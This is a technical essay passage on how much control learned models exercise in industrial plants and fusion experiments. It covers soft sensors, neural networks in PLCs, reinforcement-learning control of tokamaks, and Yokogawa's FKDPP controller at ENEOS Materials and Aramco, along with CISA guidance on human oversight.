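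### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and their partner agencies include a table of AI uses at each Purdue level in their guidance of 3 December 2025. The agencies don't grade these uses by authority, so the last column below applies the six grades to their descriptions.

| Level | Examples in the guidance | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
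| 0 | Field devices supply data for training models or spotting deviations | None, or report |
| 1 | Small pre-trained models in controllers detect anomalies, balance loads and help maintain a known safe state | Alarm, possibly a command |
| 2 | Models find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Alarm |
| 3 | Models predict maintenance needs and support operators' decisions | Report or recommendation |
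| 4 and 5 | Models and AI agents improve business workflows, analyse plant data and detect threats | Mostly report or recommendation |

Most entries in the table describe detection, prediction or advice. Only the Level 1 entry suggests that models control equipment, and it describes them as classifiers, so the model may only label a condition that ordinary logic then acts on. The agencies place predictive models mainly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on exported data.

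The agencies describe the table's entries as examples of "established and potential" applications and didn't survey anyone, so the table isn't a record of what plants do. It has no entry for a model that writes setpoints at Level 2, though model predictive controllers have done this for decades. This is partly because the guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models and treats traditional statistical modelling separately, which leaves many older fitted models outside its main focus.

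CISA tells owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and delays in response. It warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, owners should add points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors. Owners can feed recommendations from more passive systems into their existing procedure for approving changes.

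The agencies also want a fallback to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger it when the AI performs badly. Unlike a heartbeat, these thresholds can detect a program that is running but giving wrong results. For the furnace, engineers might switch the model off if its predicted outlet temperature differed from the measured one by more than 4 °C for ten minutes. The agencies' preference for pushing data outwards fits NAMUR's one-way gateway.

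NAMUR's procedure is meant to automate the return path, while the agencies would rather have a person involved. But the agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode operators' manual skills and their awareness of the plant, which would make human approval less effective. An operator who approves 480 setpoints a shift may not provide much protection. Approval is more useful for infrequent, consequential changes, such as a new operating range, with automatic limits handling the small changes in between. The guidance allows this arrangement because it uses the word "limit" rather than "prohibit", and compliance is voluntary.

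### Evidence that a model really writes

Someone with access to the plant's records can easily check a claim that a model "controls" a furnace. The first thing to request is a list of every tag the model's account can change, including those it has never used, with the clamps and move limits on each. A tag is the name of a single value in the control system, such as the outlet setpoint or the fuel-valve position. If the list is empty, the model can at most recommend. The model's limits are weaker than they look if the list includes the clamps themselves.

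A model's permission to change setpoints may go unused, so the next item to check is the history of the controller's mode. If the temperature controller spent the month in automatic, the model's setpoints had no effect, even if the program calculated and displayed one every minute. If the controller was in remote cascade, it was accepting setpoints from outside, but a separate log may be needed to show whether a person approved each one. CISA recommends recording the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines. Without a distinct identity, the log may not distinguish the model's changes from an operator's.

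The share of time in closed loop shows how far the plant relied on the model. Suppose a furnace ran for 600 of the 720 hours in a month, and the model wrote setpoints without approval for 450 of those running hours. The share is 75% of running time but 62.5% of the calendar month, so a supplier's figure means little unless the supplier states which total it used. The timing of the remaining hours also matters, because a model that operators switch off during start-ups and upsets has less authority than one they leave on at those times, even if both reach 75%.

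The model can do almost nothing even when the share is high. If it writes the same 350 °C setpoint every minute, or stays at a clamp for most of the month, the records will show a closed loop while the engineers' limits determine the temperature. The log of setpoint changes would help detect this, because it shows how often the model's account changed the value and by how much.

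## Learned models in field devices and local controllers

Some important quantities in a refinery have no gauge that measures them continuously. For example, diesel buyers care how heavy the fuel is, and a common laboratory test heats a sample and records the temperature at which 95% of it has boiled away. Suppose a refinery aims for 355 °C and must stay below 360 °C. A technician samples the distillation column's output every eight hours, and the result comes back later. Meanwhile, the column's thermometers, pressure gauges and flow meters give new readings every few seconds.

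A soft sensor uses instrument readings to estimate the result a laboratory test would give. It is probably the most common kind of learned model in field devices and local controllers, and it looks harmless because it only produces an estimate.

### How a soft sensor learns

Engineers match each laboratory result with the instrument readings from the moment of sampling, then fit a model that predicts the result from the readings. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes how they started with ordinary least squares, which finds the weighted sum of the readings that best fits the laboratory results, and later adopted neural networks and other machine-learning methods. The model should go online only after it has predicted several new sets of data well. According to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), researchers have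 given neural networks more attention than any other machine-learning method for this task.

Laboratory results are scarce. Three samples a day give 1,095 examples in a year, while a thermometer read once a minute gives 525,600 readings. A large network can easily fit the noise in a thousand examples, which is one reason to keep the model simple. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023) lists others: a linear model costs less to maintain, takes less computing and lets an engineer see which reading changed the estimate.

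Himmel and colleagues also point out that old records may no longer describe the plant accurately, because owners have changed the design or the equipment has aged and fouled. Running new experiments to replace them can mean stopping production. Because plants change, a model with fixed weights gets worse with time, and the 2024 survey found that fewer than a third of soft sensors update themselves from new samples.

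### Why the estimate acts as a command

The 2022 account describes soft sensors as "heavily deployed" in chemical, petrochemical and biological manufacturing, both for monitoring and for inferential control, in which a controller receives an estimate in place of a measurement. The account doesn't separate the two uses, so it doesn't show how many estimates reach a controller. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) treats inferential control as routine and links the performance of advanced controllers to the accuracy of the values they receive.

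Call the true value *y*, the setpoint *r* and the soft sensor's bias *b*, so that the estimate equals *y* + *b*. The controller computes its error from the estimate:

*e* = *r* − (*y* + *b*)

A PID controller's integral term keeps the output moving until *e* = 0, which means

*y* = *r* − *b*

If the diesel's soft sensor reads 2 °C low, *b* is −2, so the true boiling temperature settles at 357 °C, 2 °C too high, and the margin below the limit shrinks from 5 °C to 3 °C. This happens however the controller is tuned, as long as the loop is stable, the bias changes slowly and the valve has room to move.

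A controller with only proportional action would pass on less of the soft sensor's error. The process would shift by *GK*/(1 + *GK*) of the bias, where *K* is the controller's gain and *G* is the lasting change in the process per unit of controller output. If *GK* is 4, a bias of −2 °C raises the true value by 1.6 °C. Adding integral action removes the lasting difference between the soft sensor's reading and the setpoint, which raises the true value by the full 2 °C.

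Operators can't see this error on the control screen. The controller has driven the estimate to 355 °C, so the trend shows a flat line on target, and nobody has changed the setpoint. Only an independent measurement, here the next laboratory sample, reveals the bias. If the laboratory reports 357 °C for a sample taken when the estimate was 355 °C, engineers or their software can add 2 °C to every later estimate. This correction can also introduce errors. If a technician typed 353 °C by mistake, the software would subtract 2 °C instead. The estimate would then read 4 °C low, and the controller would take the diesel to 359 °C, within a degree of its limit, even though the technician has no permission to change a setpoint.

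Soft sensors can disturb a control loop through faults other than bias. Some switch between several simple models as conditions change, and the 2023 study of such designs warns that a jump in the estimate at the switch can make an advanced controller unstable. Recurrent networks respond to past readings as well as present ones, which adds a delay or an oscillation to the loop. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) applies stability theory to loops that contain such a network. A soft sensor can therefore pass every accuracy test on recorded data and still disturb the loop once a controller acts on its estimates.

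### Running a network inside the PLC's cycle

A PLC repeats the same cycle for as long as it has power. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a tool for proving that PLC programs behave correctly, the PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at once, so that the program works from a single snapshot of the plant. It then runs the program and copies the results to the output modules, which drive the actuators. Finally, it handles communications and resets a watchdog timer to confirm that the cycle finished properly. One cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds.

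Any neural network in the program has to share the cycle time with the rest of the code. If the cycle is 10 ms and everything else takes 7 ms, the network has 3 ms. A network that needs 4 ms delays all of the program's outputs, including those that don't depend on the network, and a long enough overrun trips the watchdog. Engineers call this a hard real-time requirement, because a correct result that arrives too late counts as a failure.

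Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controllers, sells software that runs trained models under this requirement. Engineers collect data from the controller and train a model in an ordinary tool such as PyTorch. They export it to ONNX, a standard format for trained models, and convert the result into a file the controller can load. The PLC program then calls the model in each cycle, much as it would call a timer or a PID block. Engineers who prefer not to program can configure a ready-made object that runs the model at a fixed interval.

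The PLC stores the model's output as a number in memory, and the program code that follows determines how it affects the process. That code might log the number, compare it with a threshold and raise an alarm, pass it to a PID block as a measurement, or copy it to the output for the fuel valve. An inspector therefore has to check the program as well as the model.

Beckhoff's function block for these calls also returns a flag that shows whether the call failed, so the program can hold the last good value or switch to a conventional rule. Like a heartbeat signal, the flag can't show whether the answer is sensible, so the program also needs to apply its own limits after the call. Proof tools may help check those limits. Since a PLC reads its inputs once per cycle, a tool such as *ESBMC-PLC+* can assume they could take any value and check whether a claim holds in every future cycle. An engineer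 could presumably treat the network's answer the same way and prove that the valve command stays between 30% and 50% whatever the weights are, although this wouldn't show that the command is a good one.

### Average speed and worst case

A neural network's average speed is a poor guide to whether it will meet a controller's deadline. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2026) timed networks for the control system of MAST Upgrade, a British fusion experiment whose shape controller runs every 100 microseconds (µs). A single network took 50 µs on average, but the slowest 1% of calls took 190 µs or more. At 10,000 cycles a second, a program that waited for the network each time would be at least 90 µs late about a hundred times a second.

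Software designed for very small processors, which reserves all its memory at the start, reduced the variation. The system averages the outputs of eight networks, which run on separate processor cores and deliver a new result every 5 to 5.6 ms. The fast control loop runs every 100 µs without waiting for them, so it uses each result for 50 cycles or more.

Beckhoff offers a similar arrangement for models too large to fit in the cycle. Its *Execute AI model* describes a call that sends the data to a separate server program, with a timeout and a priority, while the PLC carries on. *Predict()* specifies that the PLC program may use the answer only once the server has finished, and the function block records the largest number of PLC cycles that an answer has needed. Copying the data to the server still happens inside the cycle, and a big image can overrun it. A colour photograph of 2,000 by 2,000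 pixels holds about 12 million bytes, and shrinking it to 224 by 224, a common size for image networks, cuts that to about 150,000. Beckhoff's *Performance, latencies and configuration* notes that the server's graphics processor resizes images faster than the PLC does, but resizing there requires copying the full image to the server.

These manuals show what the product can do, but not how many factories run a neural network in a PLC or how often its output reaches an actuator.

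### A camera that fires a reject gate

Beckhoff's manual gives "good part or bad part" as an example of what a classifier can decide, and on many production lines the natural next step is to remove the bad parts. This is a hard case because the network only sorts pictures into two classes, but the result triggers a gate or a jet of air.

For example, a conveyor might carry parts 100 mm apart at 1 metre a second, under a camera half a metre before the gate. Ten parts pass every second. The network has less than 500 ms to classify each part before it reaches the gate, and it must also finish one part every 100 ms on average or a backlog builds up. A network that takes 60 ms per part meets both requirements. Five parts are always between the camera and the gate, so the PLC has to store a result for each. If the PLC matches results to parts only by their order and loses one, every later result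 is assigned to the wrong part.

On this line, the network has write authority over the gate even though the PLC sends the command, because a change in the network's output, with everything else the same, changes what the gate does. Of the six grades, it belongs in direct controller output, since no person approves the action and no process controller stands between the network's output and the actuator.

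Even so, the network's authority is narrow, because each on-or-off command affects a single part, whereas a wrong fuel-valve position goes on heating the oil. The harm comes from repeated errors, since the line handles 36,000 parts an hour. If 1% are faulty and the network misses one faulty part in twenty, 18 faulty parts an hour go to customers. If it also rejects 0.5% of the good ones, the factory throws away about 178 good parts an hour. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so anyone who can edit it controls the gate as surely as whoever trained the network.

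The surrounding logic can narrow or widen this authority. Requiring a second sensor to agree before the gate fires would narrow it. Many engineers would stop the line after, say, 20 rejects in a row, because something upstream has probably broken. That rule is sensible, but it widens the authority, because a dirty lens that causes false rejects can then halt production, which the gate alone could not do.

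A classifier can also sit very close to fast machinery without commanding it. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) describes a network on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The network classifies light signals from DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego, and packs 18 outputs at a time into a format the experiment's control system can read. Any effect on the machine depends on how the control system uses those outputs.

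### The tokamak experiment of 2022

The clearest public example of a learned model in direct, fast control comes from a physics laboratory with a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold plasma, a gas so hot that it has become electrically charged. Coils around the vessel shape the plasma and keep it off the walls. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better but tend to drift up or down, and the drift grows within milliseconds unless the coils correct it.

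*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. The usual design has separate PID loops for the plasma's position and current, plus an outer loop that reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic readings and corrects it. A team from the centre and DeepMind replaced all of these loops with the one network. It read 34 wire loops, 38 magnetic probes and the currents in 19 coils, and sent a voltage command to each coil 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging took up half of every 100 µs cycle, which left the network 50 µs.

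The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, running 5,000 copies of a plasma simulator in parallel, generally for one to three days. They rewarded the policy for keeping the plasma's shape, position and current near their targets. They also added delays and noise to the simulated sensors and varied the plasma's properties from run to run, so that the policy would work on a machine that differed from the simulator. A second, larger network evaluated the policy's actions during training. The team put only the policy network, which had about 266,000 parameters, on the real machine and did not adjust its weights there.

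In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network at a set time. In the basic test, the network's root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 cm for the boundary, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. The network also produced more unusual shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 ms.

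This controller learned its limits in simulation rather than having them imposed by clamps, as on a furnace. The team ended a simulated run, with a large penalty, whenever the policy exceeded a coil-current limit or entered a region where the simulator was unreliable. The learned avoidance is stored in the policy's weights and holds only as far as the training generalises, whereas a clamp works even when the model fails. The policy also settled slightly off target on some quantities, much as a controller without an integral term does.

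### From 2023 to 2026

The DeepMind and Lausanne groups first worked on that last weakness. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reported a smaller steady-state error, shorter training and new experiments on TCV. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues applied the method to a different task, steering the plasma away from tearing instabilities, which can ruin confinement.

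*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on another machine. The network, also trained in simulation, sent commands to 18 shaping coils every 250 µs. The researchers switched it on towards the end of a discharge to avoid disturbing other scientists' work. In an early test it held the plasma's centre, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall, partly because the heating was stronger than in the reference case used for training. Controllers trained with a revised method kept the shape accurate to within 1.5 cm. Each controller worked with only one wiring arrangement of the coils, and DIII-D's staff sometimes change the wiring between discharges.

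*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that took over vertical control in more than ten discharges on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese energy company ENN. The policy was about as accurate as the PID controller, with typical errors of 1 to 5 mm, and drove the coil less hard. The researchers added a plain integral term outside the network to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine. They note that PID and its close relatives remain the operational baseline on most devices.

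A later design at TCV no longer lets the network set voltages. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with the 2022 paper, describes a network that works out the coil currents that should produce a wanted shape. Conventional controllers then turn those targets into voltages. The paper cites concerns about whether learned policies transfer from simulation to reality and whether end-to-end control is compatible with protecting the machine. It calls the new arrangement "a layer of separation" between the network and the hardware. The network's authority has thus moved from direct output to writing setpoints.

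Marshall and colleagues used a similar approach on MAST Upgrade. Their networks supply a table of numbers that the ordinary controller uses to determine which coils to adjust for a given error in plasma shape, and the control system applies its protection limits to the resulting requests. Before using the networks for control, the team ran them alongside the normal controller for three discharges and logged the requests they would have produced. These matched the requests from the original research software almost perfectly. The test confirmed that the software worked as intended, but it couldn't show how the plasma would respond. The team reports successful active control since then.

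Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) continue research on end-to-end policies in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*. They count five tokamaks where reinforcement learning has controlled the magnets. Their own controller, so far tested only in simulation, takes over a few tens of milliseconds after the plasma forms, then raises the plasma current and shapes the plasma. It reached the intended type of configuration in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and still held it at the end in 58%.

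The tokamak experiments are not industrial practice. A discharge on these machines lasts seconds, with specialists watching and a conventional controller ready before and after, whereas a refinery furnace may run for years. The experiments do prove that a neural network can meet deadlines far shorter than those of almost any PLC.

### Which of these uses write

| Use | Effect of the output | Public evidence |
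|---|---|---|
| Soft sensor shown on a screen | Reports | Surveys and textbook accounts describe wide industrial use |
| Soft sensor feeding a controller | Shifts the process as a setpoint change would | The same accounts treat it as normal practice; the share of soft sensors used this way is unclear |
| Network called by a PLC program | Anything from a log entry to a valve position | Beckhoff's manuals, which document capability |
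| Camera verdict that fires a gate | Commands an actuator, one part at a time | Beckhoff's manual supports the classification step only |
| Light-signal classifier at DIII-D | Classifies | A technical paper on the hardware |
| Networks on TCV in 2022, DIII-D and EXL-50U | Command coil voltages | Detailed experimental papers, all from laboratories |
| Networks on TCV in 2026 and MAST Upgrade | Set or shape the targets of conventional controllers | Detailed experimental papers, all from laboratories |

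Learned models at this level are probably most widely used in factories, where the least evidence about them is published. Physicists publish their control rates, errors and failures, but manufacturers have little reason to report that a soft sensor drifted by 2 °C or that a camera system rejected good parts. ENEOS Materials provides a fuller public record of a learned model that moves valves in commercial production, but that model works through the plant's control system and controls a process far slower than a plasma.

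## Reinforcement learning that moves valves through the plant control system

A distillation column takes minutes to respond when a valve moves, so a learned controller has far longer to compute each move than one on a tokamak. Learning which moves are good is the harder problem, because no plant manager would allow thousands of failed attempts on a column that is making a product for sale.

### Building the controller step by step

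*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes carrying out the procedure on equipment small enough to experiment with. Takami and Asahizawa worked for Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and Matsubara for the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In their rig, a pump sends water to the highest of three tanks, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the lowest. The controller adjusts one valve on the pipe into the top tank to keep the bottom tank 30% full. The valve changes the bottom tank's level only after a delay, which makes the level hard to hold by hand.

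The designers first chose the state, the set of readings that the controller receives. It consisted of six numbers: three tank levels, two flows and the valve's position. Next they chose the actions. Every two seconds the controller could open or close the valve by 1 or 3 percentage points, or leave it alone. The reward for each step was

*R* = 0.1 × (30 − |*L* − 30|)

where *L* is the level in the bottom tank, in per cent. A level of 30% earns 3 points, 20% earns 2 and an empty tank earns nothing.

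A controller that chased only the next reward might keep the valve wide open until the tank passed 30%, with more water already on its way down. Reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore maximise the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

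Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 moves, after which the program updated its policy. Thirty trials took about four hours. By then the policy opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the level reached 30%. The level settled after 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds under a PID controller, which overshot. The PID controller then held the level closer to 30%, averaging 29.96% compared with 31.36% for the learned policy. The PID controller was tuned with a 1942 method that tends to produce overshoot, so more careful tuning would probably have narrowed the gap in speed.

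The 82-second result depended on a state with readings taken four times per step, which let the policy respond to how fast the levels were changing. A version with one reading per step failed to hold the level steady, and its results varied widely over ten repeats.

Running 30 trials is practical on water tanks. On a column where the controller moves the valves every 15 minutes, 30 trials of 200 moves would take 1,500 hours, or about two months, and the early ones could spoil the product. Engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator, as the tokamak teams did, but errors in the simulator carry over into the policy. If the simulated column warms up faster than the real one, the policy may add more steam while the first addition is still taking effect.

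The reward also can't guarantee safe behaviour. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints, which the controller must never break, a major remaining challenge in process control. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), says his company's software "punishes" the controller as the process moves away from the desired outcome. As on the TCV tokamak, such a penalty only discourages the policy from crossing a boundary, so the plant still needs limits outside the policy.

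### Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute developed Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), the algorithm used in the plant cases below. They presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), where they applied it to a simulated plant making vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints.

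The core of the algorithm is older. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, give every action *a* in every state *s* a preference, written Ψ(*s*, *a*). The policy turns preferences into probabilities:

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(ηΨ(*s*, *a*)) ÷ Σ exp(ηΨ(*s*, *a*′))

The sum is over all actions available in that state, and the positive constant η sets how strongly the policy favours the leading action.

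Their basic update rule averages over every state that might come next, which requires a complete model of the plant. Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, give a form that needs only a record of what happened. If action *a* in state *s* earned reward *r* and led to state *s*′, then

new Ψ(*s*, *a*) = Ψ(*s*, *a*) + *r* + γ*M*(*s*′) − *M*(*s*)

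where *M* is the average preference in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An action gains preference if its reward plus the discounted prospects of the next state beat the average for the current state. Otherwise it loses some.

Suppose that in one state of the water tanks, holding the valve gives a reward of 2.0 and opening it gives 2.5, and both lead to equally good states. The preferences start equal and η is 1. Each round of updates widens the gap between them by 0.5, so the probability of opening the valve rises from 50% to 62%, then 73%, then 82%, and passes 99% after ten rounds. Because the policy shifts gradually, one misleading sample can't overturn it.

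Azar and colleagues derived this behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the policy changes. The penalty is 1/η times the relative entropy between the new and old policies, which measures how much their probabilities differ. They proved that, with exact updates, the policy approaches the best possible one as the rounds continue. With inexact updates, the bound on the loss depends on the average of the accumulated errors, so random errors tend to cancel. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a plant's temperatures and flows vary continuously.

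The "kernel" in the name is a function that measures how similar two states are. The program uses it to estimate preferences in an unfamiliar state from those in similar states, so it doesn't need a table of every possible combination of readings. "Factorial" refers to splitting the choice of action among several agents. With five possible moves per valve, ten valves have 9,765,625 joint moves, but ten separate agents have only 50 moves to compare in total. However, each agent faces a process that behaves differently whenever the other agents change their policies. Penalising sudden policy changes should reduce this problem.

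Miao and colleagues point out that FKDPP doesn't use deep neural networks and can choose only among discrete actions, such as fixed valve steps. They had a reason to stress FKDPP's limits because they were proposing a successor, although one of them, Cui, had also worked on FKDPP. They report that FKDPP beat a strategy designed by human experts on production, profit and safety in the vinyl acetate simulator.

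Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a close variant on a commercial simulator of the same process and got a less striking result against a stronger baseline. They describe its performance as comparable to state-of-the-art model-based control. They say its advantage is that it learned its policy without any knowledge of the process model.

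### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

FKDPP's first long run on a commercial process took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a unit that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the unit until April 2022, when it sold that business to ENEOS and the business became ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat topped up with steam. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset this balance.

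In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the two valves with the DCS and with advanced process control. Yokogawa proposed a trial in 2020, and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised it. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the model in it. They then compared the model's choices with past operating records, checked what it did when problems had occurred, and asked experienced operators to judge its instructions on live data.

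Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. He spoke at the users' conference of Yokogawa, which sponsored the article. Sakura says the team returned the model to training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

For six months, the model could only propose valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The model then ran in closed loop for 840 consecutive hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports that operators never took over manually and that no product fell outside specification. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have adjusted the valves 3,360 times in that period.

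Rule-based limits restricted the model's actions, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the model and return to ordinary DCS operation. During the 35 days, several operators phoned one staff member to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nobody stopped it, since the run was continuous. Operators who can stop a model may therefore still want permission to do so, and the 840 hours of continuous operation partly reflect their managers' confidence in the model.

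Returning this column to ordinary operation means adjusting the valves manually, because conventional automation had never managed the task. The fallback therefore depends on manual skills, which CISA warns can erode with heavy reliance on AI.

The model went back into use after a scheduled maintenance shutdown and stayed in use for the rest of the year. Outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C between seasons, and the composition of the feed changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. Sakura said that by 2026 it had run in routine production for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. It is meant to keep the liquid within 5% of the target level, and staff would like to tighten that to about 2%.

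The companies' accounts differ on whether the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant. The March 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could still be used after modifications during a routine shutdown. Yokogawa's customer story says that engineers put a new, more stable version into operation in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. Both could be true if the announcement refers to a different shutdown or if the new version was ready before the modifications. Otherwise, the evidence that one trained model kept working after the equipment was modified is weaker than the announcement suggests.

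### What the 40% measures

The companies report that the model cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the 2023 announcement, the comparison is with the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be only part of the steam the column needs. If a column used 10 tonnes an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut in those 4 tonnes would save 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the total.

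The figure is plausible for this kind of task. An operator who checks the valves every 15 minutes has reason to keep extra steam flowing in case of sudden cold, while a program that monitors the column continuously can run closer to the limit. But the companies measured the saving themselves and haven't publicly explained how they corrected for changes in weather, feed or production rate. Maintenance could also have affected the result, since cleaning a heat exchanger, for example, would let the column recover more waste heat regardless of who or what controlled the valves.

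Manual control was the natural baseline at Yokkaichi because operators were already running the column by hand, which is also why ENEOS chose it. Sakura says his team didn't want to replace conventional control where it already worked well, so they looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning could take over a job conventional automation had left to people, but not whether it would save anything on a column where a model predictive controller already works.

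It is also hard to judge how difficult the job was for conventional methods. Staff say that a person can't operate two valves at once but FKDPP can. Model predictive controllers also coordinate several valves, so this explains FKDPP's advantage over an operator better than it explains why the earlier automation failed. The plant might have needed a better process model or more engineering time. A fair test would run FKDPP and a newly designed predictive controller in alternating weeks on the same column, with the same limits.

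### Several agents at Fadhili

In the next large case, Yokogawa announced on 29 October 2025 that FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which form acids in water. Plants of this kind wash the gas with an amine solution that absorbs both, then heat the solution with steam to drive them off so that the solution can be reused.

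Yokogawa introduced several coordinated agents at Fadhili in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. As at Yokkaichi, its engineers trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant through Yokogawa's own DCS, so the existing safety functions still applied. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a steadier process and much less manual intervention.

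The two companies announced these figures while still carrying out a detailed evaluation. That evaluation needs to include a baseline for the savings, because the announcement doesn't describe how the unit ran before. It also needs to cover the purity of the treated gas, for which the announcement gives no figure. Circulating less amine saves both steam and pumping power, but if the flow drops too far, more hydrogen sulphide stays in the gas.

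Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had already exceeded expectations. In an interview published that December, Gopalakrishnan called Fadhili a success story and stressed that several agents were controlling one facility, but he gave no new measurements. The project is evidence that Yokogawa could connect more than one learned controller to a large gas plant. Based on these accounts, the size of the savings is still provisional.

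### An operator's task with a controller's output

The Yokkaichi model is difficult to place in the Purdue levels. It replaced an operator who watched the column and adjusted it every 15 minutes, a supervisory task that fits Level 2 in pace and purpose. But an operator at that level usually enters setpoints, while the model sets the valve positions directly.

In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa distinguishes AI that sets the manipulated variable, AI that enters setpoints for existing controllers, and AI that only proposes setpoints to people. On the six-grade scale, these are direct controller output, closed-loop setpoint write and recommendation, respectively. The company puts FKDPP in the first group, and Sakura likewise describes the project as AI directly controlling outputs. Gopalakrishnan's interview is less clear, since he recalls operators changing both valves and setpoints, but he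 was summarising the project from memory.

The model therefore does a Level 2 job but sets valve positions directly, as a Level 1 controller does. The DCS passes on its commands and can limit them, but no PID loop corrects a poor valve position. If the model left the steam valve too far open, the column would drift until the model's next move, an alarm or an operator corrected it. The process is slow, so this is less dangerous than on fast equipment. Operators used to leave the valves alone for about 15 minutes at a time, so a single bad move within the limits would probably do little damage before someone could respond.

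As with the furnace optimiser in the cloud, what the software's output reaches matters more than where the software runs. Gopalakrishnan says that Yokogawa develops the model and trains the agents off site, then installs a small program that needs only a connection to the DCS through OPC, a standard way for industrial programs to exchange data. He presents the small installation as a security advantage, and it does avoid opening the control system to a cloud service. But the connection still allows the program to write valve positions, and an intruder could use that access.

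Yokogawa also began selling FKDPP software for its edge controllers on 27 February 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Moving the policy to an edge controller would not by itself change what it is allowed to do.

### How many plants use it

A reliable count of reinforcement-learning controllers in working plants is hard to find, because companies have little reason to announce failed controllers and some may keep successful ones quiet. The closest substitutes are the searches behind Yokogawa's claims to be first. In February 2022, the company surveyed cases of AI directly changing a manipulated variable in a chemical plant and concluded that the 35-day run had no precedent. Yokogawa also claims that ENEOS Materials was the first to formally adopt reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, citing a March 2023 search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics.

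Both searches used narrow definitions that exclude neural-network predictive controllers, which plants have used since the 1990s, and learned programs that only send setpoints to conventional loops. The claim that ENEOS Materials was the first plant to use reinforcement learning to set outputs directly is credible, but it rests on what companies had made public. It would be wrong to call ENEOS Materials the first plant with "AI control".

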